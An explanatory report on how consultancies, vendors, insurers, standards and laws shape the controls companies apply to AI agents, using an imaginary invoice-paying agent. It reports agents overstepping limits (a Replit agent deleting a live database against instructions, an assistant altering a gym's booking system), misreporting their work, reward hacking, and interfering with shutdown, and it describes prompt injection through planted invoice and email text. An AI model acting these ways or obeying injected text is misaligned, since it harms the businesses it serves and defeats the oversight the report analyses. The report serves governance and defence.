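# How consultancy and vendor frameworks shape what companies check in AI agents

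## What is being governed, and who writes the rules

An AI agent is software that uses a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to pursue a goal by calling tools that can, for example, send email, change records or make payments. Companies that run agents need a list of safeguards, and they usually take one from consultancies, accounting firms, software makers, auditors or standards bodies, most of which also sell something to the companies that follow it. The list then influences what a company checks before an agent goes live, what its software blocks, and what an auditor later asks to see. It is harder to find out whether the list also lowers the chance of harm.

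### What an agent does, and why older checks fit it badly

A chatbot returns text for a person to act on, while an agent also takes the action itself. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes an agent as usually combining a language model with external tools, data sources, memory and a way of planning. Banks already use such systems for ordinary office work. At the Singaporean bank DBS, agents draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026).

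A simpler, imaginary case is enough for most purposes. A company uses an agent to read and pay supplier invoices that arrive by email. The agent may pay up to $1,000 per transaction without approval, and a person in the finance department must approve anything larger. The mailbox accepts email from anyone.

This company probably tests its accounting software already, and it may have a policy on chatbots, but neither set of checks carries over well to the invoice agent. The strategy consultancy Bain points out in its guidance on agents that the person who reads a chatbot's draft is an important safeguard. Below $1,000, the invoice agent has no such reader, so its mistakes take effect directly, and some can't be undone. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier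 than the gym allowed. The assistant also took another customer off a waiting list, which it could not undo. No attack was involved, and the assistant was trying to book a class its user wanted. Bain also recounts a more damaging case from 2025, in which a coding agent on the platform Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, against repeated instructions, and then wrongly reported that nobody could restore it.

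Agents also vary from one run to the next. Conventional payment software that rejects a $1,001 invoice in a test will keep rejecting such invoices until someone changes the code or the settings. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an agent given what looks like the same prompt may act differently, because the model's output is partly random and its context and surroundings change. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an agent operating a computer's screen may succeed at a task once and fail when it tries again. Researchers measure this consistency with pass^k, the probability that k runs of one task all succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, pass^k equals p^k. An agent that handles a given invoice correctly on 95% of runs would then have a 0.95^20, or about 36%, chance of getting it right 20 times in a row.

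Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate an agent's consistency from its skill. For each task they compute (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and average the result over tasks. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, as does one that always fails, while an agent that succeeds in half its runs on every task scores 0. This measure of consistency is part of a profile of twelve measures that they applied to 15 models on two benchmarks. They found that two years of model releases had brought large gains in accuracy but only small ones in reliability. Newer models may have changed the size of that gap, but the distinction between accuracy and reliability still holds. They also note that compliance auditing gets harder when an agent's sequence of actions differs between runs.

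The system itself also changes when a supplier updates the model, an engineer adds a tool, or someone expands what a password gives access to. Hsu and colleagues observe that such changes can put an agent outside its limits without anyone at the company deciding to do so.

A language model receives both its instructions and the data it processes as text, whereas conventional software can keep the two apart. This allows prompt injection attacks, in which an outsider hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an invoice with a line telling it to send this month's payment to a new account. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email that persuades an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Bain advises companies to keep instructions and content strictly separate, which is sound advice but hard to follow completely. The Directorate says strong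 controls on inputs are a partial remedy for many such risks.

### The vocabulary of checking

A *control* is a measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a harm. Examples include the $1,000 cap, a rule that two people must approve each new supplier, and possibly a page in the staff handbook. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects several definitions in its glossary entry *security control and privacy control*, and the broadest covers any process, policy, device or practice that modifies risk. A handbook page that nobody opens does not meet that definition, because it has no effect on risk. Whoever writes a list of controls cannot tell whether each one will modify risk, because that depends on the company that adopts the list.

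Accountants have long had terms for this difference. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies in the United States. Under *AS 2201*, its standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, an auditor examines two properties of a control. *Design effectiveness* means that the control would achieve its aim if competent people with the right authority ran it as prescribed. *Operating effectiveness* means that such people do run it as designed.

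The invoice agent's cap has a design flaw. It limits each payment but not the total, so a fraudster can collect $9,000 by sending ten invoices for $900. A daily limit of $2,000 on all payments made without approval would improve the design. But if an engineer switches that limit off during a busy week and forgets about it, the control stops operating even though its design hasn't changed, and anyone who reads only the policy will miss the problem.

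*Evidence* is whatever a checker accepts as proof of a control, such as a document, a setting, a log or a test result. The PCAOB ranks an auditor's methods from weakest to strongest as inquiry, observation, inspection of documents and re-performance, and inquiry alone is never enough. For the payment cap, these methods would be, in order, asking the finance manager, watching a payment go through, reading the setting and the logs, and submitting an invoice for $1,001 to see what happens. Tests that cover a longer period provide stronger evidence.

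That ranking comes from financial auditing, and it suits a cap written in conventional code very well but an instruction in the agent's prompt less well. If the company has only instructed the agent never to pay an unfamiliar bank account, one refusal in a test is weak evidence of how it will handle the next hundred invoices.

Logs also have weaknesses. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a scenario similar to the invoice agent. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems and reviews the permissions only once, at launch. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access and approves payments. The audit log looks legitimate because every action carries the agent's trusted identity. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) proposes a minimum record for any action that changes something outside the agent. The record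 would show on whose authority the agent acted, which rule applied and what the verdict was, what data the agent saw at that moment, what it was about to do, whether anyone approved an exception, and a reference number from the outside system, such as a purchase order number. The proposal is based on a review of 24 sources and a worked example, with no trial in a company, but it is still a useful test of whether a log could settle a dispute about a payment.

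*Scope* means the products, units and activities that a certificate or an audit covers. It is easy to get wrong with agents. Hsu and colleagues argue that assessments should cover the deployment, meaning a specific model with its tools, credentials and owner at a specific time. A product with read-only access in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with credentials for a live system. A certificate for the platform under the invoice agent may be genuine but may not cover anything the company configured itself, such as the $1,000 cap.

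An *attestation* is a statement, made after a review, that specified requirements have been shown to be met. A company can make one about itself. The entry *attestation* (2013) in Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), adds that such a statement gives no legal guarantee on its own. *Certification* is attestation by a third party, according to *What is certification?* (2021) from the International Accreditation Forum (IAF). The IAF, an association concerned with vetting certifiers, closed at the start of 2026. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) certifies nobody, according to its page on *conformity assessment*, so a company that wants a certificate against an ISO standard goes to an outside certification body.

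Business software buyers more often meet SOC 2, which is strictly an attestation report by an independent accountant, not a certificate. Pierce (2026), who performs these audits for a living, calls it the report that most online software companies get asked for during a sale (*What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*). According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), the fuller version, Type 2, contains a description of the system, management's assertion about it, the auditor's opinion on the design of controls and their operation over a stated period, and the auditor's tests with their results. The auditor's opinion covers only the system in that description.

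NIST's definition of *security control assessment* covers results, which nothing above does. It requires checking whether controls produce the desired outcome, as well as whether they are in place and working. The desired outcome is meeting the system's security requirements, which is narrower than reducing losses.

A *framework* is an organised list of governance aims and controls that anyone may publish. A *standard*, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management, is a framework that a recognised body issues through a formal process. Teaching material on trade law from the Jean Monnet Program (2025) distinguishes standards, which are voluntary, from technical regulations, which are mandatory. However, a voluntary standard can become binding if a customer writes it into a contract. The law firm Pillsbury says NIST's work on agents is not binding, but that NIST's frameworks often influence what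 supervisors expect and what buyers demand.

Voluntary lists matter most where official guidance leaves a gap. In April 2026, the US federal banking agencies issued guidance on how banks should manage the risk of their models. Hsu and colleagues report that it does not cover generative and agentic AI. A bank that wants to know what to check in those systems has to look elsewhere.

### Who writes the lists, and what they sell

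Strategy consultancies publish free guidance and sell the projects that carry it out. McKinsey's *AI agents are gaining autonomy. Is governance keeping up?* (2026) addresses leaders who must decide which safeguards and oversight agents need, and McKinsey advises such leaders for a fee. The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) sell both similar advice and audits, so they have an interest in what companies build and in what auditors later examine.

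Analyst firms, of which Gartner is the best known, sell research that companies use to choose software. *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), from a smaller firm called Frontier, covers 46 vendor families and offers that give a fair picture of the market. Some vendors, including Microsoft, Salesforce, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, run the platforms on which companies build agents. Others, such as Credo AI, Holistic AI and OneTrust, make governance software, which keeps an inventory of a company's AI systems and tracks the checks on them. Software makers have an obvious reason to recommend the controls their products already have.

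Specialist audit firms like Pierce's sell the attestation report. Insurers sell cover, and the questions on their application forms are in effect a list of controls. Insurers can also lose money when a control fails, which gives them a reason to care about results that an author of free guidance lacks. ISO sells copies of its standards, while NIST, a government agency, publishes its framework for free. New groups keep entering the field. Hsu and colleagues, several of whom work with the AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons, object that the governance tools on the market each use their own format, and they propose a new one for everyone to share.

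The sellers' lists have some value. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, which have no agent product or consulting project to sell, recommend much of what Bain recommends, including a central register of agents, minimal permissions, human approval for risky actions and a way to roll back. The sellers' commercial interest shows more in the purpose of their advice. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to consider dropping a low-value process instead of automating it. Bain also advises a narrow start, with reversible actions, but as the first step towards giving agents more autonomy. If the company with the invoice agent followed the agencies' advice, it might well decide not to let the agent make payments.

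### From author to outcome

Between the person who writes a control and the harm it should prevent lie several handovers:

author → adoption → control list → software setting → evidence → audit → outcome

The invoice agent's rules might originate with a consultancy that recommends spending limits for agents. The company adopts the advice, perhaps because a large customer asked about agent governance. Its risk team turns the advice into a checklist item that requires approval for any payment above $1,000. An engineer turns the item into a setting in the *control plane*, the software layer that registers agents, grants permissions, applies rules to their actions and keeps logs. An auditor then samples the logs as evidence. The company may or may not make fewer bad payments as a result.

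Any of these handovers can fail while the others look fine. Koch and Wellbrock describe one failure they call the governance-to-action closure gap, in which the rules define what an agent may do, but nobody has fixed the point at which the software can stop a particular action or how the company could later prove that it did. In one of their examples, a company keeps a list of approved suppliers, but its purchasing agent sends a valid-looking order to a supplier who is not on it. The agent had read an old record, and nothing checked the order before it went out. In another, the agent stops for approval, but the log omits who gave it. They also describe the opposite mistake, a rule so coarse that it blocks a legitimate emergency purchase.

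The outcome is the part an audit is least likely to check. An auditor can confirm that the $1,000 cap is switched on, logged and working without learning whether it reduces the company's losses from bad invoices. To find that out, somebody has to count the bad payments with the cap and without it.

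## How a framework spreads from its author to its users

The company with the invoice agent will probably adopt its list long before anyone makes that count, for reasons that don't require evidence that the controls reduce losses. An important customer may insist on the list, or a statute may protect companies that follow it. Insurers ask about controls, and consultants bring a list already written.

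### Customers and their supplier rules

Many large buyers send suppliers a questionnaire before signing a contract, and Microsoft publishes the rules behind its own. Suppliers enrolled in its programme must confirm each year that they meet its Data Protection Requirements, and those that provide AI systems must also meet the AI requirements in Section K. According to Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026), suppliers must show that they meet Section K by either paying an independent assessor to check them against it or submitting an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Microsoft therefore accepts the certificate but doesn't require it, a distinction that people could easily miss in a sales conversation.

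Microsoft's definition of an AI system includes software that takes actions in a real or virtual environment. Section K would therefore cover a firm that sold Microsoft an invoice agent, or one that only configured or hosted someone else's agent.

Microsoft's enforcement is strong for a private list, and few of the controls on an agent are likely to be enforced as firmly. Every supplier in the programme has a status of Green or Red, and Microsoft's purchasing tools check for Green before a deal can go ahead. A supplier that takes more than 90 days to complete its annual confirmation turns Red and gets no new purchase orders for work the programme covers. New suppliers can't start work until they have finished the process, according to Microsoft's *SSPA* page.

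Microsoft receives less evidence than this suggests. The assessor's letter must be free of reservations, and the supplier must fix every failing before submitting it. This gives suppliers a good reason to fix problems, but it means that Microsoft doesn't see what the assessor found. The rules on scope are also inconsistent. Microsoft asks suppliers of online software for a certificate against ISO 27001, the information security standard, that covers the service named in the contract, and tells them not to send one for a data centre. For AI systems, it asks for ISO 42001 without saying what the certificate must cover. Microsoft's reviewers may well check the scope anyway, but a supplier could send a certificate that covers a different product.

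The AI requirements arrived with version 10 of the rules on 23 September 2024, according to Schellman's *Microsoft’s SSPA Program Update* (2025). Version 12 has 63 requirements, down from 67, and Schellman's *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026) attributes most of the change to a tidying of Section K. A small number of assessors and compliance software makers sell services based on these rules. Schellman is one of Microsoft's preferred assessors, as Schellman (2025) notes, so its free guides to the rules also advertise its assessments. Drata offers the same rules as a ready-made framework in its compliance software, with features for collecting the evidence, according to its *Maintain Eligibility with Microsoft SSPA*.

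Microsoft's AI and ISO 42001 terms took effect about nine months after ISO published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. By then, hardly anyone could have held a certificate long enough to show that it prevented incidents.

### Laws that reward a framework

Legislators can give companies a reason to adopt a voluntary framework. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, an AI law in force since 1 January 2026, sets civil penalties of $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that a company cannot cure. It also lists circumstances in which a defendant is not liable, one of which involves NIST's Generative AI Profile, a companion to NIST's main AI framework.

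The passage is awkwardly drafted. It covers a defendant who discovers a violation through outside feedback, testing, following state guidelines, or an internal review process. Substantial compliance with NIST's profile or another recognised framework appears within the item on internal review. On a natural reading, then, the passage protects a company that follows such a framework and finds its own violation by internal review. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) presents substantial compliance as if it were enough by itself. The narrower reading fits the sentence better, but a court may have to decide.

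Either way, the protection is limited, though a company that hears an adviser call it a "safe harbour" may expect much more. The Act bans particular misuses, such as developing an AI system with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material, and an agent that pays a forged invoice would not normally fall under it. Only the state attorney general can sue, after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. The protection also covers only the state's case, so it wouldn't help against a claim from a supplier whose money went to the wrong account.

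Colorado's 2024 AI law contained a defence that named both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, according to the insurance reference publisher IRMI. To use it, a company would have had to discover and cure its violation as well as follow the framework. No company ever used the defence, because Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before the law took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the replacement dropped the duties to manage risk and assess impacts.

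The Colorado General Assembly's new statute, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies from 1 January 2027 to automated tools that materially influence decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and insurance. Companies that use these tools must notify the people affected, keep records for three years and, where commercially reasonable, offer human review of a bad outcome. The Act gives companies no defence for following a framework, but it does describe one control, human review, in detail. The reviewer must be trained, have access to the relevant evidence and have authority to overturn the decision, and must not simply default to the system's output. A certificate for a management system won't show that a particular reviewer met any of these requirements.

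For two years, a consultant could truthfully tell a client that Colorado's law would offer a legal defence to companies that followed ISO/IEC 42001. That defence no longer exists, so any client that sought certification to get it has paid for protection it won't receive, though the work may have been useful in other ways.

The new start date also has opponents. Elon Musk's xAI sued to stop the old law, and Davis Wright Tremaine warned that a new motion in that case could delay its successor. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, has asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), it objects that the state's October draft kept the January start and offered only a promise of lenient enforcement. On 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave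 1 January 2027 as the start date for both Colorado and California's privacy rules on automated decisions.

California also considered a legal reward for outside checking but settled on a much smaller one. According to Pillsbury, an early version of its bill SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. Under the final act, signed on 9 September 2026, an audit against a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. Audits are voluntary, and the state has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for the auditors it will designate, according to the bill tracker GovBuddy's copy of the text, *SB 813* (2026). CIO Dive reports that a companion act creates a state register of AI auditors.

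Under SB 813, the state agency must consider published standards and frameworks when it writes its criteria, align with them where practicable, and let companies reuse audits prepared for similar purposes. This is sensible administration, but it also gives an early framework an advantage over a better one published later.

In the European Union, the AI Act will require risk management, logging and human oversight for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 40, a system that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to meet the duties those standards cover. EU bodies agreed in May 2026 to delay the requirements, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists this delay among the pressures behind Colorado's retreat from its own AI Act. The EU requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 or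 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the *National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The White House has used a voluntary agreement instead of a law. At the end of September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December the companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, with deadlines for control standards and board reviews to follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the accord non-binding.

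Oddly, the auditors are due before the standards they might audit against. Some auditors will presumably bring their own lists of things to check, and later audits could copy what the first ones cover. The accord applies only to its signatories, not to the many companies that use their models, so any influence on an invoice agent would be indirect.

### Analysts and insurers

Analyst firms influence which products a company considers. Gartner's best-known format is the Magic Quadrant, a chart that places vendors by "completeness of vision" and "ability to execute". Forrester, a rival, publishes a similar comparison called the Wave. Gartner has now published its first Magic Quadrant for AI governance platforms, and Monitaur, which sells such software, advertises that it was named a "Visionary" in it.

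A chart of this kind makes AI governance platforms look like a normal purchase and gives buyers a shortlist. In *The Sociology of a Market Analysis Tool* (2009), the sociologists Neil Pollock and Robin Williams studied how Gartner makes these charts and concluded that they play an important part in how companies choose software. Vendors have a reason to build whatever the analysts score. Neither axis measures whether a vendor's customers have fewer incidents, which would be hard to find out.

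Monitaur's website also gives companies reasons to buy whether a rule is new, narrower, postponed or missing. It warns banks that the April guidance on model risk leaves them exposed because agents fall outside it. It promotes advice on the new documentation and review duties in Colorado, where the legislature had just cut the old ones. It tells insurers that the EU's delay "isn't a reprieve" but a 16-month runway for building governance. Each point is defensible on its own, but together they show that the sales argument depends little on the direction of regulation.

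Insurers can influence controls by refusing cover as well as by asking questions. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses that exclude generative AI claims from general liability policies, for use from January 2026. Such policies mostly cover injury and property damage to others, so a stolen invoice payment would usually fall under crime or cyber insurance. But a company that loses part of its general cover may look for a specialist policy, and the specialist insurer will want to know how the company controls its agents.

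Cyber insurance offers a precedent for how seriously a company has to take those questions. In 2022, in *Travelers v. International Control Services*, the insurer asked a federal court to cancel a policy after a ransomware attack. The customer had stated on its application that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, but it had protected only part of its systems that way. The customer agreed to the cancellation. A company that gives a wrong answer on its application can therefore lose its cover just when it needs it. Insurers asked about that control because they had been paying for break-ins. They have far less claims history for agents, so they may start with borrowed questions. AIUC-1, a commercial certificate for agents, is an attempt to link certification and insurance directly.

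Insurers also have lists to answer. According to Monitaur, the association of US state insurance regulators has piloted an AI evaluation tool with four exhibits, ahead of a nationwide rollout planned for November.

### Toolkits that lead to paid work

The Big Four accounting firms publish frameworks for responsible AI and usually charge more for the services that go with them. PwC has offered a Responsible AI Toolkit since 2019, with frameworks and processes that its consultants adapt to each client. In 2025 it added a service called Assurance for AI, in which its staff examine a client's AI systems and report on them. A client may therefore first read PwC's ideas about controls for free, then hire its consultants to apply them, and later pay for an examination based on them.

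Consultancies can also use standards written by others for the same purpose. A brochure from KPMG's Swiss firm, KPMG (2025), introduces ISO/IEC 42001 by listing what an AI management system helps an organisation do: define responsibilities, identify risks, ensure transparency, manage data quality, address ethical concerns and monitor its systems. These are all activities a consultant can help with, and the list does not include outcomes such as fewer incidents or smaller losses.

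The advice can still be good, since a firm that has done the same project for many clients may have learned from them. But a firm that sells both advice and assurance has a strong commercial reason to prefer a common list, because it can train its staff once and reuse its templates. Auditor independence rules limit how far it can sell both services to the same client, though it can still advise one company and provide assurance to another.

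### Why lists converge before the results are in

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, argues that three pressures make organisations in the same field more alike, a process it calls institutional isomorphism. *Coercion* comes from governments and from other organisations that a company depends on. *Imitation* happens when managers don't know what works and copy a company that looks successful. *Professional norms* spread through shared training, associations and hiring. DiMaggio and Powell expected all three to operate even without evidence that becoming alike makes an organisation more efficient.

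Microsoft's supplier programme is coercion in this sense, although no law is involved. It also relies on professional norms. Microsoft accepts qualified ISO auditors as assessors, as well as people with links to certain accountancy bodies and people certified by privacy or information systems audit associations. People with the same qualifications have often studied the same material, so they are likely to ask a supplier for similar evidence.

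Imitation is probably the strongest of the three for agents, because their results are hard to see. A company can easily see a certificate on a competitor's website, but it can't see the fraudulent payments that the competitor's agent refused to make, and competitors rarely publicise the ones their agents did make. A manager who copies the certificate is acting fairly reasonably on the information available. After an incident, following a recognised framework is also easier to defend than inventing one.

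In *Management Fashion* (1996), Eric Abrahamson argued that consultancies, business schools and publishers compete to supply techniques that appear both rational and new, since managers need to look as if they are keeping up. Success in that market depends on timing and presentation as well as on results. Barry Staw and Lisa Epstein, in *What Bandwagons Bring* (2000), studied large American companies that the press associated with popular techniques such as total quality management. These companies did not perform better economically, but they were more admired and paid their chief executives more. Quality programmes are very different from spending caps on software, so the finding shows only that a technique can bring rewards without improving results.

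The number of companies certified against ISO/IEC 42001 is uncertain. The best source is ISO's annual survey, which counts valid certificates from accredited certification bodies, meaning those that an outside authority has vetted. The survey is slow to come out, with results for the end of 2020 published in October 2021, according to the IAF (2021). That edition covered twelve standards, none of them on AI because ISO/IEC 42001 did not exist yet. Press releases are a poor substitute because companies announce new certificates but seldom lapsed ones, and they may not mention whether the certifier was accredited.

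Growth rates for new standards can also overstate new adoption. Certificates for ISO 45001, on health and safety at work, rose by 392% in 2020, two years after ISO published it, but much of that rise came from companies switching from OHSAS 18001, the older standard it replaced. ISO/IEC 42001 has no such predecessor, so a similar jump would be better evidence of new adoption, though it would start from a very small base. The number of certificates also doesn't measure how many agents are covered, because one certificate may cover a dozen agents or none.

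### The case for a shared list

The Australian Signals Directorate's advice and Bain's most likely overlap because the controls make sense. Security engineers have advised giving software as few permissions as possible since the 1970s, so two lists can agree without one copying the other. A company that starts without a framework will probably take longer to reach the same advice, and in the meantime may give its agent credentials it shouldn't have, such as the finance director's password.

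Shared lists also prevent a lot of duplicated checking. If 30 buyers each assess the same 40 suppliers, they carry out 1,200 assessments, while a certificate that all the buyers accept reduces the number to 40. Microsoft spares its suppliers some of this work by accepting an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in place of a separate check against Section K. The Chamber of Commerce wants Colorado's rules to fit existing compliance programmes for much the same reason. Small suppliers gain most, since they can't afford a compliance department to answer 30 different questionnaires.

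This is a strong argument for having common lists but a weaker one for any particular list, because the saving is the same whether or not the certificate tests something useful. The saving depends on buyers accepting the certificate without looking much further, so they are less likely to notice what it leaves out.

A shared list can improve quickly if its owner wants it to. Microsoft revised its AI requirements between 2024 and 2026, while Colorado spent those two years replacing a law that never took effect. But until someone corrects a gap in the list, every company that adopted it has the same gap. If a popular list requires a cap on each payment but not on the daily total, a fraudster who gets past one company's cap with a batch of small invoices can try the same thing on every other company that uses the list.

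## What the consultancy frameworks tell companies to check

Most of the agent frameworks are short enough that a finance manager could read half a dozen in an afternoon. They agree on a lot. A company could satisfy some of their advice just by writing a document, but other parts would be hard to fake.

### Bain's five areas

Bain argues that most companies control generative AI through documents and meetings, such as intake assessments and review boards, and that these can't keep up with hundreds of agents that each act thousands of times a day. It wants companies to put the rules in the control plane as code instead, and groups them into five areas.

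The first is *identity*. Each agent gets its own credentials and a job description with explicit limits. Its permissions expire, and every action can be traced to the person who authorised it and is accountable for the result. A central register lists each agent's owner, permissions, degree of autonomy and permitted models, and it includes pilots and agents still in development.

*Behaviours* covers what a running agent can do and consume. Bain wants each agent to run in a sealed environment where the platform limits how many tools it can chain together, how long it can run and how much it can spend, and blocks some actions. The agent states its plan and a person confirms it before the agent does anything irreversible. When something goes wrong, circuit breakers stop the agent, or the work passes to simpler rules or to a person.

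Bain seems to use "spend" mainly to mean the computing bill, since it discusses the term alongside runaway reasoning loops and agents that call other agents. The invoice agent could stay within a strict cap on that bill and still pay out large sums. Info-Tech Research Group's *Govern Enterprise AI Agents While Preserving Innovation* recounts press reports of an agent that gave small cryptocurrency tips to people online. It misread the transfer-size settings and sent one user everything in its wallet, then worth about $441,000. Nobody could reverse the payment. A cap on each transfer would have stopped it, unlike a cap on computing costs.

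The third area, *context*, covers what the agent reads. Bain wants companies to keep instructions separate from content and to manage documents, emails and spreadsheets as carefully as database records, with rules on classification, retention and access. For the invoice agent, someone would have to decide which supplier contracts the agent may rely on and remove the expired ones.

Bain's best advice comes under *observability and evaluation*. An agent can run without errors and still report payments it never made, so Bain tells companies to verify its work against the systems it touched. A finance team, for example, would check the bank's record instead of the agent's message, which works however unreliable the agent's account is. Bain also wants a tamperproof audit trail that a non-engineer can follow, and it counts a kill switch as a control only once it has been tested. In a companion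 article, Bain estimates that evaluation makes up about 60% of the work on an agent, with building and monitoring at 20% each. That is only a rule of thumb, but many project plans give evaluation a much smaller share.

The last area is *accountability*. Bain concedes that no supervisor can review thousands of actions a day, and that a kill switch is useless to someone who doesn't know when to press it. Bain therefore relies on the other four areas for warning signals. It also recommends that new agents start on synthetic data, then work alongside people, then serve a small group of users.

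### Forrester's 39 controls

Forrester's AEGIS (Agentic AI Enterprise Guardrails for Information Security) framework is mainly for heads of security. *Introducing AEGIS* outlines six domains: governance, identity, data, application security, threat management and "Zero Trust", an approach in which no user or program gets access just for being inside the company's network. Only clients can read the full report.

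The most useful idea in AEGIS is *least agency*. Security teams have long limited what a program can access, and least agency also limits what it can decide. The invoice agent needs access to the payment system, but under least agency it could pay only approved suppliers.

Forrester's *The AEGIS Framework* puts least agency late in the rollout. The first three months go to governance, including documented objectives and some rules in code. Identity and data security come next, followed by checks on how developers build and change agents. Least-agency constraints and enforced limits on connections to other software come after twelve months. A company can change the order, but one that followed it as written and launched its invoice agent in month four would run the agent for at least eight months without the limits that distinguish AEGIS from older security advice.

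Forrester also suggests five controls to start with, chosen by how many items each matches in five other frameworks and laws. The control with the most matches, 33, is a function that governs and oversees AI. Ranking controls this way saves paperwork, because one piece of work satisfies many lists, but the number of matches is a poor guide to how much harm a control prevents. For example, a rule that stops payments to unfamiliar bank accounts might match only two or three items and still prevent most of the losses.

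All 39 AEGIS controls in Forrester's matching exercise refer to both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. This shows that every AEGIS control has a counterpart in the ISO standard, but not that every ISO requirement has a counterpart in AEGIS. The exercise therefore doesn't support Forrester's bigger claim, that a programme aligned with AEGIS also aligns with the other two. A list with only one control, "set up an AI governance function", would also score 100% on Forrester's measure. Forrester itself warns that frameworks often use the same words in different contexts.

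AEGIS is firmer than most frameworks on human approval. Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* describes approval gates for actions with irreversible effects as mandatory controls. Forrester also gives clients advice that its vendor customers may dislike. In *Turn AEGIS Controls Into An Agentic AI Security Stack*, it complains that clients far too often buy a technology first and then look for controls it might satisfy. It tells them to find the missing control, check whether software they already own covers it, and only then consult Forrester's list of sample vendors.

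### The accounting firms

The Big Four are networks of national firms, so one brand can publish several lists. KPMG has two, each with ten entries. *Deploying trustworthy AI* (2026), from KPMG's British firm, sorts AI risks under ten pillars, from accountability to sustainability. KPMG calls the controls illustrative, says that some organisations may not need all of them, and offers a customised version as a service.

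The list in *AI governance for the agentic AI era* (2025), from KPMG's American firm, is much closer to what the invoice agent needs. It includes a risk assessment, human oversight, unalterable logs and regular evaluation. Its item on shutdown is particularly good. The company sets thresholds at which the agent switches off, plans what happens to the work afterwards, and makes sure that the agent can't interfere with the switch. An engineer could test each of these. For manipulative prompts, KPMG suggests "technical controls such as meta prompting". This usually means giving a model more written instructions, which it could also misread.

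KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) covers almost exactly the invoice agent's job, including an example of an agent that performs a three-way match, the standard check that an invoice agrees with the purchase order and the delivery record. KPMG warns that linked agents can undo *segregation of duties*, the rule that the person who adds a supplier shouldn't also approve its payments. Even if separate agents handle these tasks, one flaw can affect all of them at once if they share a model. KPMG also says that a vendor's AI certificate generally doesn't address the risks in a customer's own financial reporting. This is candid, but KPMG also has a commercial interest in saying it, because companies can hire the firm to examine those risks.

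PwC's best contribution is an example in Acciarri and Sullivan's (2026) *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*. It describes an unnamed technology company, probably invented, whose agents work on four separate business platforms. One closes sales, another records the revenue, a third buys outside services and a fourth updates commissions. Every access review passes, but after nine months an internal audit finds 87 deals on which the company paid more in commission than it earned. No agent had exceeded its permissions, and nobody had looked at the whole chain. Acciarri and Sullivan recommend tracing transactions from start to finish and assessing the agents' combined powers.

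*When AI agents interact with each other* (de Boer, 2026), from PwC's Dutch firm, gives a subtler example. A pricing agent keeps approving discounts just below the level that needs a person's approval. No single discount breaks the policy, and ordinary logs won't flag the pattern. The invoice agent's $900 payments could fit the same pattern.

EY India's *Agentic AI governance* briefly lists six guardrails. Some are easy to test, such as an explicit list of permitted tools and a ban on passwords written into code. A company could meet others, such as "incident playbooks", just by having a document on file. EY's *How to control the three unique categories of agentic AI risk* (2026) separates controls that limit an agent beforehand from those that detect trouble afterwards. It also recommends testing for reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to score well without doing its job. EY's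 example is a fraud detector that flags every transaction as suspicious to raise its detection rate. According to a note at the end, generative AI helped to develop the article, and EY staff then reviewed and edited it.

Deloitte counts agent governance as mature when a company has clear limits on what agents may decide alone, real-time monitoring, and audit trails that record the full chain of actions. Deloitte's British firm goes further than its rivals in handing the checking to software. *Automating Agentic AI Governance for Banks* describes "Risk Agents" that make most of the judgements about how risky each use of AI is and pass exceptional cases to human reviewers. This would help with the volume that worries Bain, but KPMG's warning about shared models applies too, since a Risk Agent that runs on the same model as the invoice agent may miss the same problems.

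### Where the lists agree and what they leave out

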